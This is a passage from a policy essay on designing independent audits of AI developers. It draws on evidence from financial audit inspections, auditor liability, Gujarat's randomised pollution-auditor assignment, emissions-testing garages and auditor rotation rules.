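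*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) is the most relevant American study for AI because it concerns audits of companies' internal controls, which the Illinois act also requires auditors to assess. In financial auditing, these controls are the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate, and an auditor who finds a serious weakness in them must issue an adverse opinion.

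DeFond and Lennox examined 13,933 opinions for the years 2010 to 2013. They measured how often PCAOB inspectors had criticised each firm's work on internal controls, then checked whether the firm issued more adverse opinions after the inspection report came out. The criticism varied a lot. Inspectors found such problems in 3% of the Grant Thornton audits they examined in 2010 and 48% in 2013, while the rate at McGladrey rose only from 6% to 9%. The researchers controlled for permanent differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in a given year, which made their method close to a difference-in-differences comparison.

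Moving from a mild inspection report (10th percentile) to a harsh one (90th percentile) raised the predicted chance of an adverse opinion from 2.0% to 5.2%. Criticism of other parts of the firms' audits had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the harshly criticised firms were simply becoming stricter about everything.

DeFond and Lennox give several reasons to doubt that auditors issued more adverse opinions just to protect themselves. Inspectors mostly criticised inadequate testing, and never said that a firm should have given an adverse opinion instead of a clean one. Firms that had issued more adverse opinions before an inspection did not get better results in it. The extra adverse opinions were not concentrated among companies whose accounts later proved sound. Audit fees rose after harsh reports, which suggests that auditors did extra work, but fees rose only at the larger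 firms that the PCAOB inspects every year.

The improvement left a lot of room for more. These are the shares of companies that received an adverse opinion on their controls from one of the four largest firms:

| | 2005 | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clients | 10.0% | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| Clients that later had to correct that year's accounts | 19.9% | 3.8% | 9.0% |

Even in 2013, after the PCAOB had told its inspectors to focus on the problem, 91% of clients with seriously misstated accounts had received a clean opinion on the controls meant to prevent such misstatements. The published version of *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017) also acknowledges that earlier research generally found little evidence that inspections improve American audits.

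None of these studies separates the threat to the firm from the threat to the individual. Some of the pressure on individuals probably comes from their employers, since auditors told interviewers that bad inspection results hurt their pay and promotion prospects. A small AI evaluator with no established way of rewarding or promoting its auditors might pass on less of that pressure, so a regulator may need to deal with the lead auditor directly.

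### When auditors can see the inspector coming

An inspection has less effect if auditors know in advance which audit the inspector will choose. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, studied the largest American audit firms' inspections of their own partners. Partners could predict when they would be inspected and which of their audits the firm would choose. Their teams put extra effort into that audit, which improved their chance of a good rating. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, a later version of the research, found that teams returned to their earlier level of effort after a good rating but worked harder on that client's future audits after a bad one.

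Some auditors have tried to find out in advance which audits the PCAOB will inspect. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges, partly because senior staff had obtained confidential lists of planned inspections and used them to improve the files for those audits.

If AI auditing produces only about a dozen audits a year, a regulator could read every file, so auditors couldn't count on any audit going uninspected.

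Inspections can also become lenient. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post reports that the share of inspected audits with serious failures of evidence at the four largest firms was 26% in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young, it fell from 37% to 5% in two years. The post puts the chance that luck explains the fall from 20% to 8% at one in 14,000, and suggests that the PCAOB's new board or the SEC removed findings that inspectors had proposed. The evidence for this is circumstantial, since the firms may have improved or inspectors may have picked easier audits. The public cannot tell which explanation is right, because the law keeps disputes over findings confidential. If politics can weaken inspections at an established regulator, a new regulator for AI auditors would be at least as vulnerable.

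### Aviation's experience with individual and company authority

A regulator can authorise individuals to check a company's work, or authorise an organisation to choose those individuals. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has done both. It has long relied on manufacturers' own employees to approve many details of aircraft designs on its behalf. It used to appoint these employees, called designees, one by one, and could end their appointments. A 2005 rule let the FAA authorise a company instead and leave the company to select the employees. Boeing received this authority in 2009.

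Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The House transportation committee's 2020 report cited a Boeing survey from 2016, when the company was certifying the aircraft. Of the employees with delegated authority who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each new person a manufacturer selects and to assign each of them an FAA adviser. Supervisors who interfere with these employees' work on large aircraft face civil penalties. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing had made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

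The crashes do not prove that company-held authority was to blame. Boeing had not told the FAA everything important about the flight-control software involved, and designees under the earlier system also depended on Boeing for their salaries. Even so, Congress responded by strengthening the regulator's connection with individuals, and did so more by protecting them than by threatening them. The FRONTIER Act would license organisations, much as the 2005 rule did. The government would be told who the lead partner is but could not approve or reject that person. An IVO's staff would at least not work for the developer, so pressure from the developer would usually reach them through their own managers.

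### Who pays when an audit fails

A small mistake by an auditor can lead to enormous damages in a civil lawsuit, because damages depend mainly on how much other people lost. Disciplinary penalties depend instead on how badly the auditor behaved.

In many countries, a court can also make one party pay for losses that others caused. ICAEW gives the example of a £100 million fraud for which a court holds the employee who committed it 80% responsible, a software company 10% and the auditors 10%. If the employee has no money and the software company has closed, the auditors pay the full £100 million, although their share is £10 million. ICAEW is a professional body that represents auditors and so has an interest in the argument, but the problem is real. It would also arise in AI if a criminal misused a model and the developer went bankrupt.

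*The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets* (Lennox and Li, 2012) reports that open claims against the six largest audit firms in Britain rose from three in 1983 to 627 in 1993. In a traditional partnership, every partner could lose their home because of one colleague's negligence. Since 2001, British firms have been able to become limited liability partnerships. If such a firm has $50 million and owes $150 million, the partners lose what they have invested in the firm, but only the negligent partner's personal assets are at risk for the remaining $100 million.

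In theory this could make audits better or worse. Partners have less reason to watch each other, but more reason to be careful themselves, because a careful partner's assets are now safe. Lennox and Li compared 38 British audit firms that made the change with 57 that did not, using 392,987 audits from 1999 to 2008. They found no significant effect on audit fees, qualified and other modified opinions, or abnormal accruals. The estimates are precise enough to make an increase in abnormal accruals of more than 1% of assets unlikely.

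The British change did not protect the partner who made the mistake, so China offers more useful evidence on how that partner's liability affects audits. Most Chinese audit firms were limited companies, which protected even a negligent auditor's personal assets, until a reform that began in 2010 removed the protection. *Legal liability, government intervention, and auditor behavior* (He, Pan and Tian, 2017) found that auditors then issued more modified opinions, allowed less manipulation of profits and charged higher fees. Clients' share prices rose in response to the reform, so investors seem to have thought the audits were worth the higher fees.

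Research on an earlier period supports this. *Auditors' organizational form, legal liability, and reporting conservatism* (2011) covers 5,007 Chinese audits from 2000 to 2004, when a minority of firms were partnerships with unlimited liability. Those partnerships issued more modified opinions, mainly to clients in financial trouble, where such opinions are more likely to be warranted. *Audit firm legal form and fraudulent financial reporting* (2010) found more fraud among the clients of firms with limited liability. In both studies, though, cautious auditors may have been more willing to work in firms with unlimited liability, and dishonest clients may have avoided those firms.

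The Chinese and British results are compatible if the main factor is whether the person at fault has something to lose. They would then support making a negligent lead auditor pay something while protecting colleagues who did nothing wrong. But He and colleagues argue that liability mattered in China partly because other safeguards there were weak. Liability may add less where inspectors already read the audit files. AI auditing has no inspectors yet, which makes the Chinese evidence more relevant to it.

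In *Rankings report*, a 2026 trade survey of the Chinese market, one accountant says that liability risks keep rising while firms have little ability to pass the cost on to clients. Firms that cannot raise fees may cut work elsewhere or turn clients away.

### Surgeons who avoided risky patients

Lennox and Li found that British firms took on a larger share of publicly traded clients, which are riskier, once limited liability protected most of their partners' assets. This suggests that the threat of liability had discouraged firms from accepting such clients.

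Heart surgery gives clearer evidence of how people act when others can hold failures against them. In 1991, New York began publishing death rates for individual surgeons' patients. Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that the state's death rate after bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were, had fallen from 4.2% in 1989 to 2.5% in 1992. Supporters of publishing surgeons' results credited it with the decline.

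But a surgeon can also lower their death rate by refusing patients. Suppose 90 of a surgeon's patients each have a 2% risk of dying, and ten very ill patients each have a 20% risk. The expected death rate is 3.8%. If the surgeon turns away the very ill patients, it falls to 2%, even though no operation has become safer. Statistical adjustment can correct for this only if the data include everything the surgeon can see about each patient's risk.

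In a 1996 survey in Pennsylvania, which also published report cards, 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. In 2003, David Dranove and colleagues used elderly patients' records to compare both states with the rest of the country. They found that report cards had shifted surgery towards healthier patients, that costs rose, and that the sickest patients did worse.

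Jonathan Kolstad's more positive 2013 study of Pennsylvania found that surgeons improved after learning how they compared with their peers, and that this mattered about four times as much as the prospect of gaining or losing patients. A regulator could get some of this benefit by privately telling AI auditors how inspectors had graded them and their peers, without giving them a reason to avoid difficult clients.

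Auditors who refuse risky developers could do more harm than surgeons who refuse risky patients, because there are few auditors. If three of five qualified auditors turned down a developer with a history of safety problems, the developer would have only two to choose from, and they might be the least careful. A regulator could reduce this problem by allowing for the difficulty of each audit when it judges the auditor, or by assigning an auditor to any developer that all of them refuse.

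Audits can improve when some auditors leave. DeFond and Lennox found in earlier research that the law that created the PCAOB improved audits partly by driving small, low-quality firms out of the market. But accounting had thousands of people who could replace those who left. In AI auditing, if the first to leave are those with good alternatives in research, penalties could lower the average quality of the remaining auditors.

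### Protection for auditors who act in good faith

The usual case for protecting AI auditors from lawsuits starts with the size of the possible losses. If an AI-assisted cyberattack causes $2 billion of damage and the lead auditor has savings of $1 million, a claim for the full amount would deter the auditor little more than one for $1 million, since either would take everything. But even a small chance of losing everything could persuade a sensible person to refuse the job. Limiting liability to what an individual could realistically pay would therefore barely weaken deterrence, although victims would need another source of compensation, such as the developer or its insurer.

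Lawmakers could choose a narrower protection than immunity. The Hong Kong Institute of CPAs' *A Case for Professional Liability Reform in Hong Kong* proposes that professionals pay only the share of damages that matches their share of the fault, with exceptions for fraud, dishonesty, wilful default and personal injury. Under this rule, the auditors in ICAEW's example would pay £10 million instead of £100 million. Germany instead caps the amount. Since 2021, an auditor of a listed company has owed at most €16 million for ordinary negligence, with no limit for gross negligence.

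Auditors may also need protection from developers. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith. A similar promise to auditors would make it easier for them to report unfavorable findings, but would not excuse careless work.

Insurance spreads the cost of claims, but it can remove auditors' reason to be careful. Auditors should therefore pay the first part of any claim themselves, and those who do poor work should pay higher premiums. Insurers may struggle to judge whose work is poor. Lennox and Li describe how British insurers became unwilling to cover large audit firms when a surge in lawsuits made past claims a poor guide to future ones. Insurers have almost no past claims for AI audits, so they might charge every auditor the same high premium or refuse cover.

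The main objection to broad immunity is that signing an audit could then carry almost no consequences. If the FRONTIER Act's immunity for IVOs also covered the lead partner, the partner would risk little more than their reputation, and the evidence that reputational risk improves audits is weak.

This objection is weaker if a regulator can still discipline the auditor, because a suspension can deter carelessness without exposing anyone to a billion-dollar claim. Lawmakers could also make protection from lawsuits conditional on good records and the required tests. This would protect an auditor who worked carefully but missed a new kind of flaw. Auditors might then do only the required tests, so the condition should also require them to record which other risks they considered and why they did or did not pursue them.

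## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A lead auditor may fear losing the client more than being penalized for a lenient report. Under the Illinois act, the FRONTIER Act and the White House accord, the developer hires and pays its own auditor, and it can hire a different one next time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lead auditor finds a serious breach of a developer's safety framework. Reporting it raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, and losing the client would cost the auditor $600,000 in bonuses and prospects, so reporting has an expected cost of $180,000. With the odds and penalties from the earlier examples, staying silent has an expected cost of $40,000 for an unnamed auditor and $160,000 for a named one, so both would lose less by staying silent. If the developer could not replace the auditor, reporting would cost almost nothing, and even the unnamed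 auditor would do better to report the breach.

Evaluators that take no fee can face the same pressure. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators must stay on good terms with a developer to get access to its future models, which gives them a reason to soften their findings.

Some people who sell AI assurance admit the problem. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN says that auditors will always seem less impartial when the client pays. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, calls it "nearly impossible" to be a purely independent evaluator today. Both are fairly credible on this point because they are casting doubt on their own product. Sullivan's proposal that accreditors oversee audit firms calls for more caution, because established firms could gain from a requirement that newcomers struggle to meet. Accreditation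 also would not change who pays.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on what happens when the client loses control over the auditor. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants have had to hire an outside auditor every year since 1996. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and send their readings to the plant and the regulator.

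The regulator in Gujarat already certified each four-person audit team, renewed the certificate every two years, and could withdraw it for inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the readings. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

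The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
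- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen, but not when.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

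Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at some plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% did.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
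| Colleges' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Firms that worked under both systems at once reported 18 percentage points fewer compliant readings at plants under the new system than at their other clients, so the drop in false reports does not seem to be due to better firms choosing to join. A comparison that also accounts for each plant's actual pollution gives a result in the same direction, but it is too imprecise to rule out chance.

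This result suggests that a signature alone is not enough. The same firms, with the same certificates to lose, reported more honestly when someone other than the company being audited chose, paid and checked them. However, the researchers tracked firms rather than individuals, so different employees may have done the two kinds of audit.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

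The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions in pollution, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator enforced the limits, since it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit. More honest AI audits would probably also change developers' behaviour most where a bad report has serious consequences.

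### What the experiment could not separate

Every plant under the new system received every part of the reform, so the experiment provides only hints about how much each part contributed. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at these plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. Audit firms that had recently had a back-check also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised those readings might be checked too.

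Duflo and colleagues expected each part of the reform to depend on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win business despite the back-checks. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and do no more work, or return part of the fee to the plant. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of an honest audit.

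The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They warn that auditors and back-checkers might collude if the system ran for more than two years.

Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. India has since adopted national rules that require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). One clause also mentions audits assigned by a project's owner, so owners may keep some choice of auditor. The rules also hold individual environmental auditors accountable. An agency certifies them and lists them in a public register, and the government can bar them for misconduct.

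Back-checks would be harder to use for AI audits because they work best when there is a right answer. A second team could rerun a test of whether a model helps people make weapons, or confirm that a log is genuine. But whether the safeguards are adequate is a matter of judgement. If auditors earned more for agreeing with the second team, both would have a reason to give the most conventional answer.

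### Garages that compete on leniency

A fixed fee achieves little if clients can still choose the auditor. New York State sets the price of a vehicle emissions test, but drivers choose the garage. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for its age, model and mileage. Since 7% of cars failed, each additional garage meant that about one in 80 cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The first nearby rival had a much larger effect than later ones.

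Other results suggest that competition made garages lenient, although better-maintained cars in dense neighbourhoods could also have raised pass rates. Nearby rivals did not raise pass rates at garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and so had no customers to lose. Rivals also made almost no difference to pass rates for cars from 2001 onwards, whose tests were harder to manipulate. At ordinary garages, failing a test made drivers 11% less likely to return the following year.

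New garages responded to competition more strongly than established ones. This is a concern for AI auditing, where accounting and certification firms are trying to win their first clients from a handful of developers. Stricter test rules seem to have removed most of the effect, which suggests a partial remedy.

Naming the inspector would probably not have solved the problem. Inspectors earned hourly wages, and Bennett and colleagues conclude that leniency was mainly the garage's decision. This may understate the inspector's role, since inspectors in Pierce and Snyder's study stayed mostly as strict or lenient as before when they changed garages. But some garages in that study were more lenient than others even though the state knew who did each test.

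### Fixed fees, assignment and a common fund

The simplest reform for AI audits is to ban fees that depend on the result, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for audits of online platforms. The ban would cost almost nothing and would prevent a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report. But an auditor's main reward for leniency is the next contract, which the ban does not affect. Leniency could win repeat customers for New York garages that inspected cars, even though they charged the same price whether a car passed or failed. Lawmakers could also prevent developers from ending an audit contract early, but this would protect the auditor only until the contract came up for renewal.

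A regulator could instead assign an auditor to each developer, so that auditors couldn't win new clients by being lenient. Assignment is harder when there are few qualified auditors. A random draw could send a biosecurity specialist to judge a company's defences against hackers, and every new team would spend weeks learning how the developer works. Duflo and colleagues anticipated this problem in complex industries and suggested assigning auditors for longer than a year. The regulator could also draw from a shortlist of teams with the right skills and no conflicts of interest.

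Assigned auditors would still have a reason to please a developer that could offer them consulting work or access for their own research. A ban on such arrangements would limit what auditors can learn, because the organisations that know most about advanced models learned much of it by working with developers. The regulator would also need to do the security checks on auditors itself. If a developer could reject individual assessors, as OpenAI can in its pilot with Transluce, it could cite security to keep out strict ones.

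Developers could instead pay into a common fund that pays the auditors. Brundage and colleagues also list payments by insurers or by businesses that use AI, and a levy on the whole industry. The levy could be small. If 12 audits a year cost $5 million each, the total would be $60 million, or 0.06% of an industry revenue of $100 billion.

The main danger is that whoever controls the fund could underfund it, particularly if the government wanted to please developers. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by writing a formula for the levy into the law. Even with a common fund, developers could still shop for lenient auditors unless someone else chose the auditor. A flat fee also lets an auditor keep more of the money by doing less work. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular payment model, since there is little evidence from outside Gujarat.

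### Licensed verifiers that compete

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2023. The government would set the level of safety developers must achieve and license private regulators to check it, and developers would have to pay one of them. Dean Ball has argued for a version called private governance, and the non-profit Fathom turned it into model legislation. The FRONTIER Act's IVOs follow a similar model. Supporters argue that private experts understand AI better than legislators do, and that competition will make private regulators keep improving their methods.

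If AI developers choose and pay independent verification organisations (IVOs), the IVOs may compete by being lenient. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) compares them to the credit-rating agencies that gave risky securities high ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The companies issuing the securities chose and paid those agencies. The government could revoke the licences of lenient IVOs, but Weil argues that it would need enough expertise to question their technical judgements. If it had that expertise, there would be less reason to rely on private verifiers.

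Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, replies that verifiers will want to protect their reputations and their licences. But the bad reputations King describes are for being slow, incompetent or expensive. Developers would avoid a verifier for any of these reasons, but they might also avoid one for being strict. Licences did not prevent leniency in New York, even though in 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 inspections of its testing garages, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

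A better reply to Weil is that checking verifiers takes fewer experts than replacing them. If the field produced a dozen audits a year, a government team that could properly repeat two or three of them would give every verifier a reason to be careful. The team would still need to be very good and willing to contradict a powerful company.

The conflict of interest matters more if a certificate also protects the developer from lawsuits, as it would have under California's SB 813. Weil argues that a developer would then do whatever earned the certificate instead of looking for the best ways to reduce risk. Under Connecticut's more cautious pilot, certification would help a developer in court but not protect it completely.

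### Paying verifiers for vigilance

Governments could also pay private verifiers directly, but paying them only for catching unsafe behaviour can backfire. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han showed this in *Both Eyes Open* (2024) using evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more become more common. They compared this scheme, called "bounty incentives", with "vigilant incentives", which reward every verifier except one that the government finds to have missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

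Developers may learn how careful their verifier is, and a bounty for catching them can then reward carelessness. Suppose a developer cuts corners only when its verifier is careless. A careful verifier spends an extra $200,000 and earns no bounty, because the developer behaves well and there is nothing to find. A careless verifier spends nothing extra and catches the developer 20% of the time, so a bounty of $1 million earns it $200,000 on average.

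Now suppose the government pays each verifier $1 million but withholds the money if it discovers a missed violation. The careful verifier keeps $800,000 after its extra costs. The careless verifier misses the violation 80% of the time. If the government discovers half of those misses, the careless verifier earns an average of $600,000, so being careful now pays better.

In this example, the government must discover at least a quarter of the misses. If it discovered only 10%, the careless verifier would earn $920,000 on average. Vigilant incentives therefore still require back-checks, and the government must also judge which failures a competent verifier should have noticed. The earlier proposal to plant flaws would help with both, because a planted flaw could expose a careless verifier even if the developer always behaved well and there was nothing else to miss.

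### Insurers as verifiers

Weil proposes instead requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance and letting the insurers do the verifying. An insurer has a reason to estimate a developer's risk accurately, because it has to pay the claims if its estimate is too low and loses the customer to a rival if it is too high. The insurer could employ the same experts as an IVO or hire an independent evaluator. It would also have a reason to keep monitoring the developer during the policy, and could make coverage conditional on fixing problems.

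Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-safety tester. Fire insurers helped start it in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned down and wanted honest assessments of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but their customers are often the people a faulty product would hurt, so they want the tests to be strict. An AI system, by contrast, may harm people who never chose to use it.

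This approach is weakest for the worst disasters. Suppose an insurer's policy pays out at most $5 billion, and a catastrophe costing $1 trillion has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year. Halving that chance would save society an average of $500 million a year but save the insurer only $2.5 million. For a $1 billion cyberattack with a 5% yearly chance, halving the chance would save each of them an average of $25 million a year. The insurer therefore has much more reason to investigate the risk of the cyberattack than the risk of the catastrophe.

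Weil accepts this and calls insurers the right verifiers only for losses that private capital can cover. For larger losses, he suggests government oversight, a requirement that all leading developers share the cost of a catastrophe, and punitive damages after near misses. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. Weil also argues that many precautions, such as better protection against model theft, reduce the risk of both kinds of loss. This is plausible for security, but a safeguard against an extremely rare biological attack might never prevent an ordinary insurance claim.

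Insurers also have little past data on AI accidents. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before those industries had a record of losses, and that they could charge more when a developer's risks are hard to assess. The approach also depends on courts, because an insurer risks little if victims rarely win cases against developers.

Brundage and colleagues likewise see insurers as promising clients for auditors, but their support is not fully independent, because Weil and two people from the AI Underwriting Company co-wrote the paper. The paper notes, however, that its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

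### What naming adds to an independent audit

Naming individual auditors matters less once the developer no longer chooses or pays them. An auditor with no client to lose needs little extra pressure to report a problem, and false reports in Gujarat fell by about 80% without a new signature rule. Nobody has tested whether a signature rule would have reduced them further.

Independence does less to make auditors look for problems. An auditor on a flat fee gains by skipping work, no matter who pays. Naming individual auditors can still help, as in the earlier example where it made an extra week of testing worthwhile for the auditor. Back-checks could have a similar effect if the person who did the work shared in the bonus or penalty. That would happen almost automatically at a small evaluator, but at a large accounting firm the regulator might have to hold the lead auditor directly responsible.

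A regulator that assigns auditors would need to know who leads each audit, both to check that person for conflicts of interest and to prevent the developer from asking the assigned firm for its most lenient partner. A licensing authority would need the lead auditor's name to stop someone responsible for a bad audit from moving to another IVO. Publishing names would add least under Weil's proposal, because an insurer already knows which assessors it relied on and loses money if they are wrong.

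Publicly naming auditors could make audits worse as long as developers choose their own auditors. A developer could search the published reports for a lead auditor who had never found a material deviation, then hire that person. If a regulator chose the auditor instead, developers could not use the reports this way, but journalists and researchers could still use them to question an auditor who had never found anything wrong.

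## Rotating auditors

Even an auditor whom the developer neither chose nor pays can grow too close to the people being audited. After years of weekly meetings, the lead auditor may start to accept a safety manager's claims without checking them, or repeat last year's tests because those tests found nothing. Rotation rules require the lead auditor, or the whole firm, to step aside after a set number of years.

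Familiarity seems to weaken inspections even when inspectors don't depend on the company for work. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) studied the US Food and Drug Administration's inspections of medical product plants. Plants were more likely to have a later recall if the same investigator kept returning. The agency may have sent investigators back to plants it already worried about, which would produce the same pattern. But Short and colleagues also found that auditors recorded fewer violations when they returned to a factory.

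A new auditor hasn't grown used to the developer's practices and has no earlier report to defend. The outgoing auditor has a reason to leave the files in good order, because a successor will soon read them. But the new auditor doesn't yet know where the developer keeps its records, which managers are too optimistic, or which safeguard failed two years ago. Rotation may therefore make auditors more likely to miss problems, even as it makes them more willing to report the ones they find.

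### Who must leave, and for how long

Section 203 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars a firm from auditing a listed company if the lead or reviewing partner has worked on the audit in each of the previous five years. The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* set a seven-year limit for some other partners. Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011) gives the cooling-off periods before partners can return to an audit. In the EU, Regulation 537/2014 limits how long both partners and firms can audit the same company.

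| | Longest time on one audit | Time away afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| US lead and reviewing partners | 5 years | 5 years |
| Some other US partners | 7 years | 2 years |
| US audit firms | No limit | None |
| EU key audit partners | 7 years | 3 years |
| EU audit firms | 10 years | 4 years |

EU countries can set shorter limits. They can also let a firm stay for up to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or 24 if several firms audit it jointly. The Digital Services Act's ten-year limit on auditors of online platforms also applies to the organisation.

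The regulation also has two rules meant to limit the loss of knowledge. Firms must replace senior staff one at a time rather than as a team. A departing firm must give its successor the detailed reports it wrote for the client's audit committee in earlier years.

Before Sarbanes-Oxley, American lead audit partners could serve seven years and return after two. Some commenters on the SEC's new rule warned that a short absence would let a partner stay close to the client as a "relationship partner" and then lead the audit again. Time spent as the reviewing partner counts towards the new rule's five-year limit, so two partners cannot avoid it by swapping roles.

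Another cooling-off period limits auditors' job moves. According to PolicyRisk, a person who worked on a company's audit cannot become its chief executive, finance chief or similar within the year before an audit starts. A lead auditor who must soon stop auditing an AI developer might well hope for a job there, so a rotation rule without a limit on such moves could make the auditor more lenient in the final year.

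### When a new partner takes over

The most favourable evidence comes from China. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) uses data on audit adjustments, which are corrections that auditors get clients to make before publishing their accounts. Adjustments reflect the auditor's own work more directly than abnormal accruals do. They were more frequent in the old partner's last year before a mandatory change and in the new partner's first year after it. The old partner may have wanted to avoid embarrassment when a successor read the files, and the new partner may have noticed problems the old one had missed.

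American researchers long had to guess when audit partners changed because partners' names were not public. Litt, Sharma and colleagues (*Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality*, 2014) studied companies that had recently changed audit firms and assumed that the first partner stayed for exactly five years. They found worse financial reporting in a new partner's first two years than in the old partner's last two. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017) instead got partners' names from companies' letters to the SEC. They found that companies announced more restatements after a change of partner, which suggests that new partners discovered errors their predecessors had missed.

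*On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) used confidential PCAOB records covering 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014, with 3,852 changes of partner. About 38% of the changes came before the five-year limit, so Litt and colleagues' assumption must often have been wrong.

Gipper and colleagues found that audit quality was no worse in a partner's fifth year than in the first, whether measured by accruals, restated accounts, warnings about clients' survival or inspection findings. The one exception was that companies announced more restatements in the two years after a change of partner, as Laurion and colleagues had found. The study could have detected a change in total accruals of 0.07% of assets per year of the partner's term, so it was far more sensitive than the American study of naming, which could not exclude effects of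 more than 1%.

CPA Practice Advisor (2020) reports a similar result from another study of American partners. Robert Whited, one of the researchers, said they found no improvement in the first year or two after a mandatory change.

Firms worked to keep these changes from doing harm. Total hours rose in a new partner's first year and then fell, while fees dropped and then recovered. At large clients, the incoming partner seems to have shadowed the outgoing one during the final year. Rotation made the audits more expensive to carry out but not measurably better.

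These results don't show that American partners could safely stay indefinitely, because every partner in the data faced a five-year limit, which may have been short enough to prevent a decline. Gipper and colleagues point out that a longer limit might have worked just as well. American partners also had to worry about inspectors, investors and lawyers. AI auditors have fewer such worries, so rotation might improve their work more, as it seems to have in China.

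### Partners who leave early

Gipper and colleagues also used the PCAOB's records to study partners who left an audit early. When they could not explain the change by a retirement, promotion or similar event, the client was more likely to have restated that year's accounts, and inspectors were more likely to have found serious faults in the audit. Gipper, Hail and Leuz later found in *Determinants and career consequences of early audit partner rotations* that these partners went on to lead fewer audits of listed companies and received lower ratings from their firms.

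An audit partner can lose a client for being too strict. Arthur Andersen removed Carl Bass from its work on Enron after he objected to the company's accounting. An outsider who saw only that a lead auditor had left after two years could not tell whether the auditor had been removed for being too strict.

EU law requires national authorities to pass on the reasons when an auditor resigns or a client dismisses its auditor partway through an engagement. A similar rule for AI audits should also cover cases where the audit firm replaces the lead auditor early. The regulator would need to know who led each audit, both to apply this rule and to enforce any limit on a lead auditor's term.

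### When a new firm takes over

Italy has made listed companies change audit firms every nine years since 1975, and from 2006 it also made audit firms change the partner on each audit after six years. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, 2020) uses data from 2006 to 2012 to separate the effects of the two changes. Its measures of manipulated profits were 26% to 36% lower when the partner changed, with no further improvement when the firm changed. Share prices also tracked reported profits more closely after a change of partner, but less closely after a change of firm.

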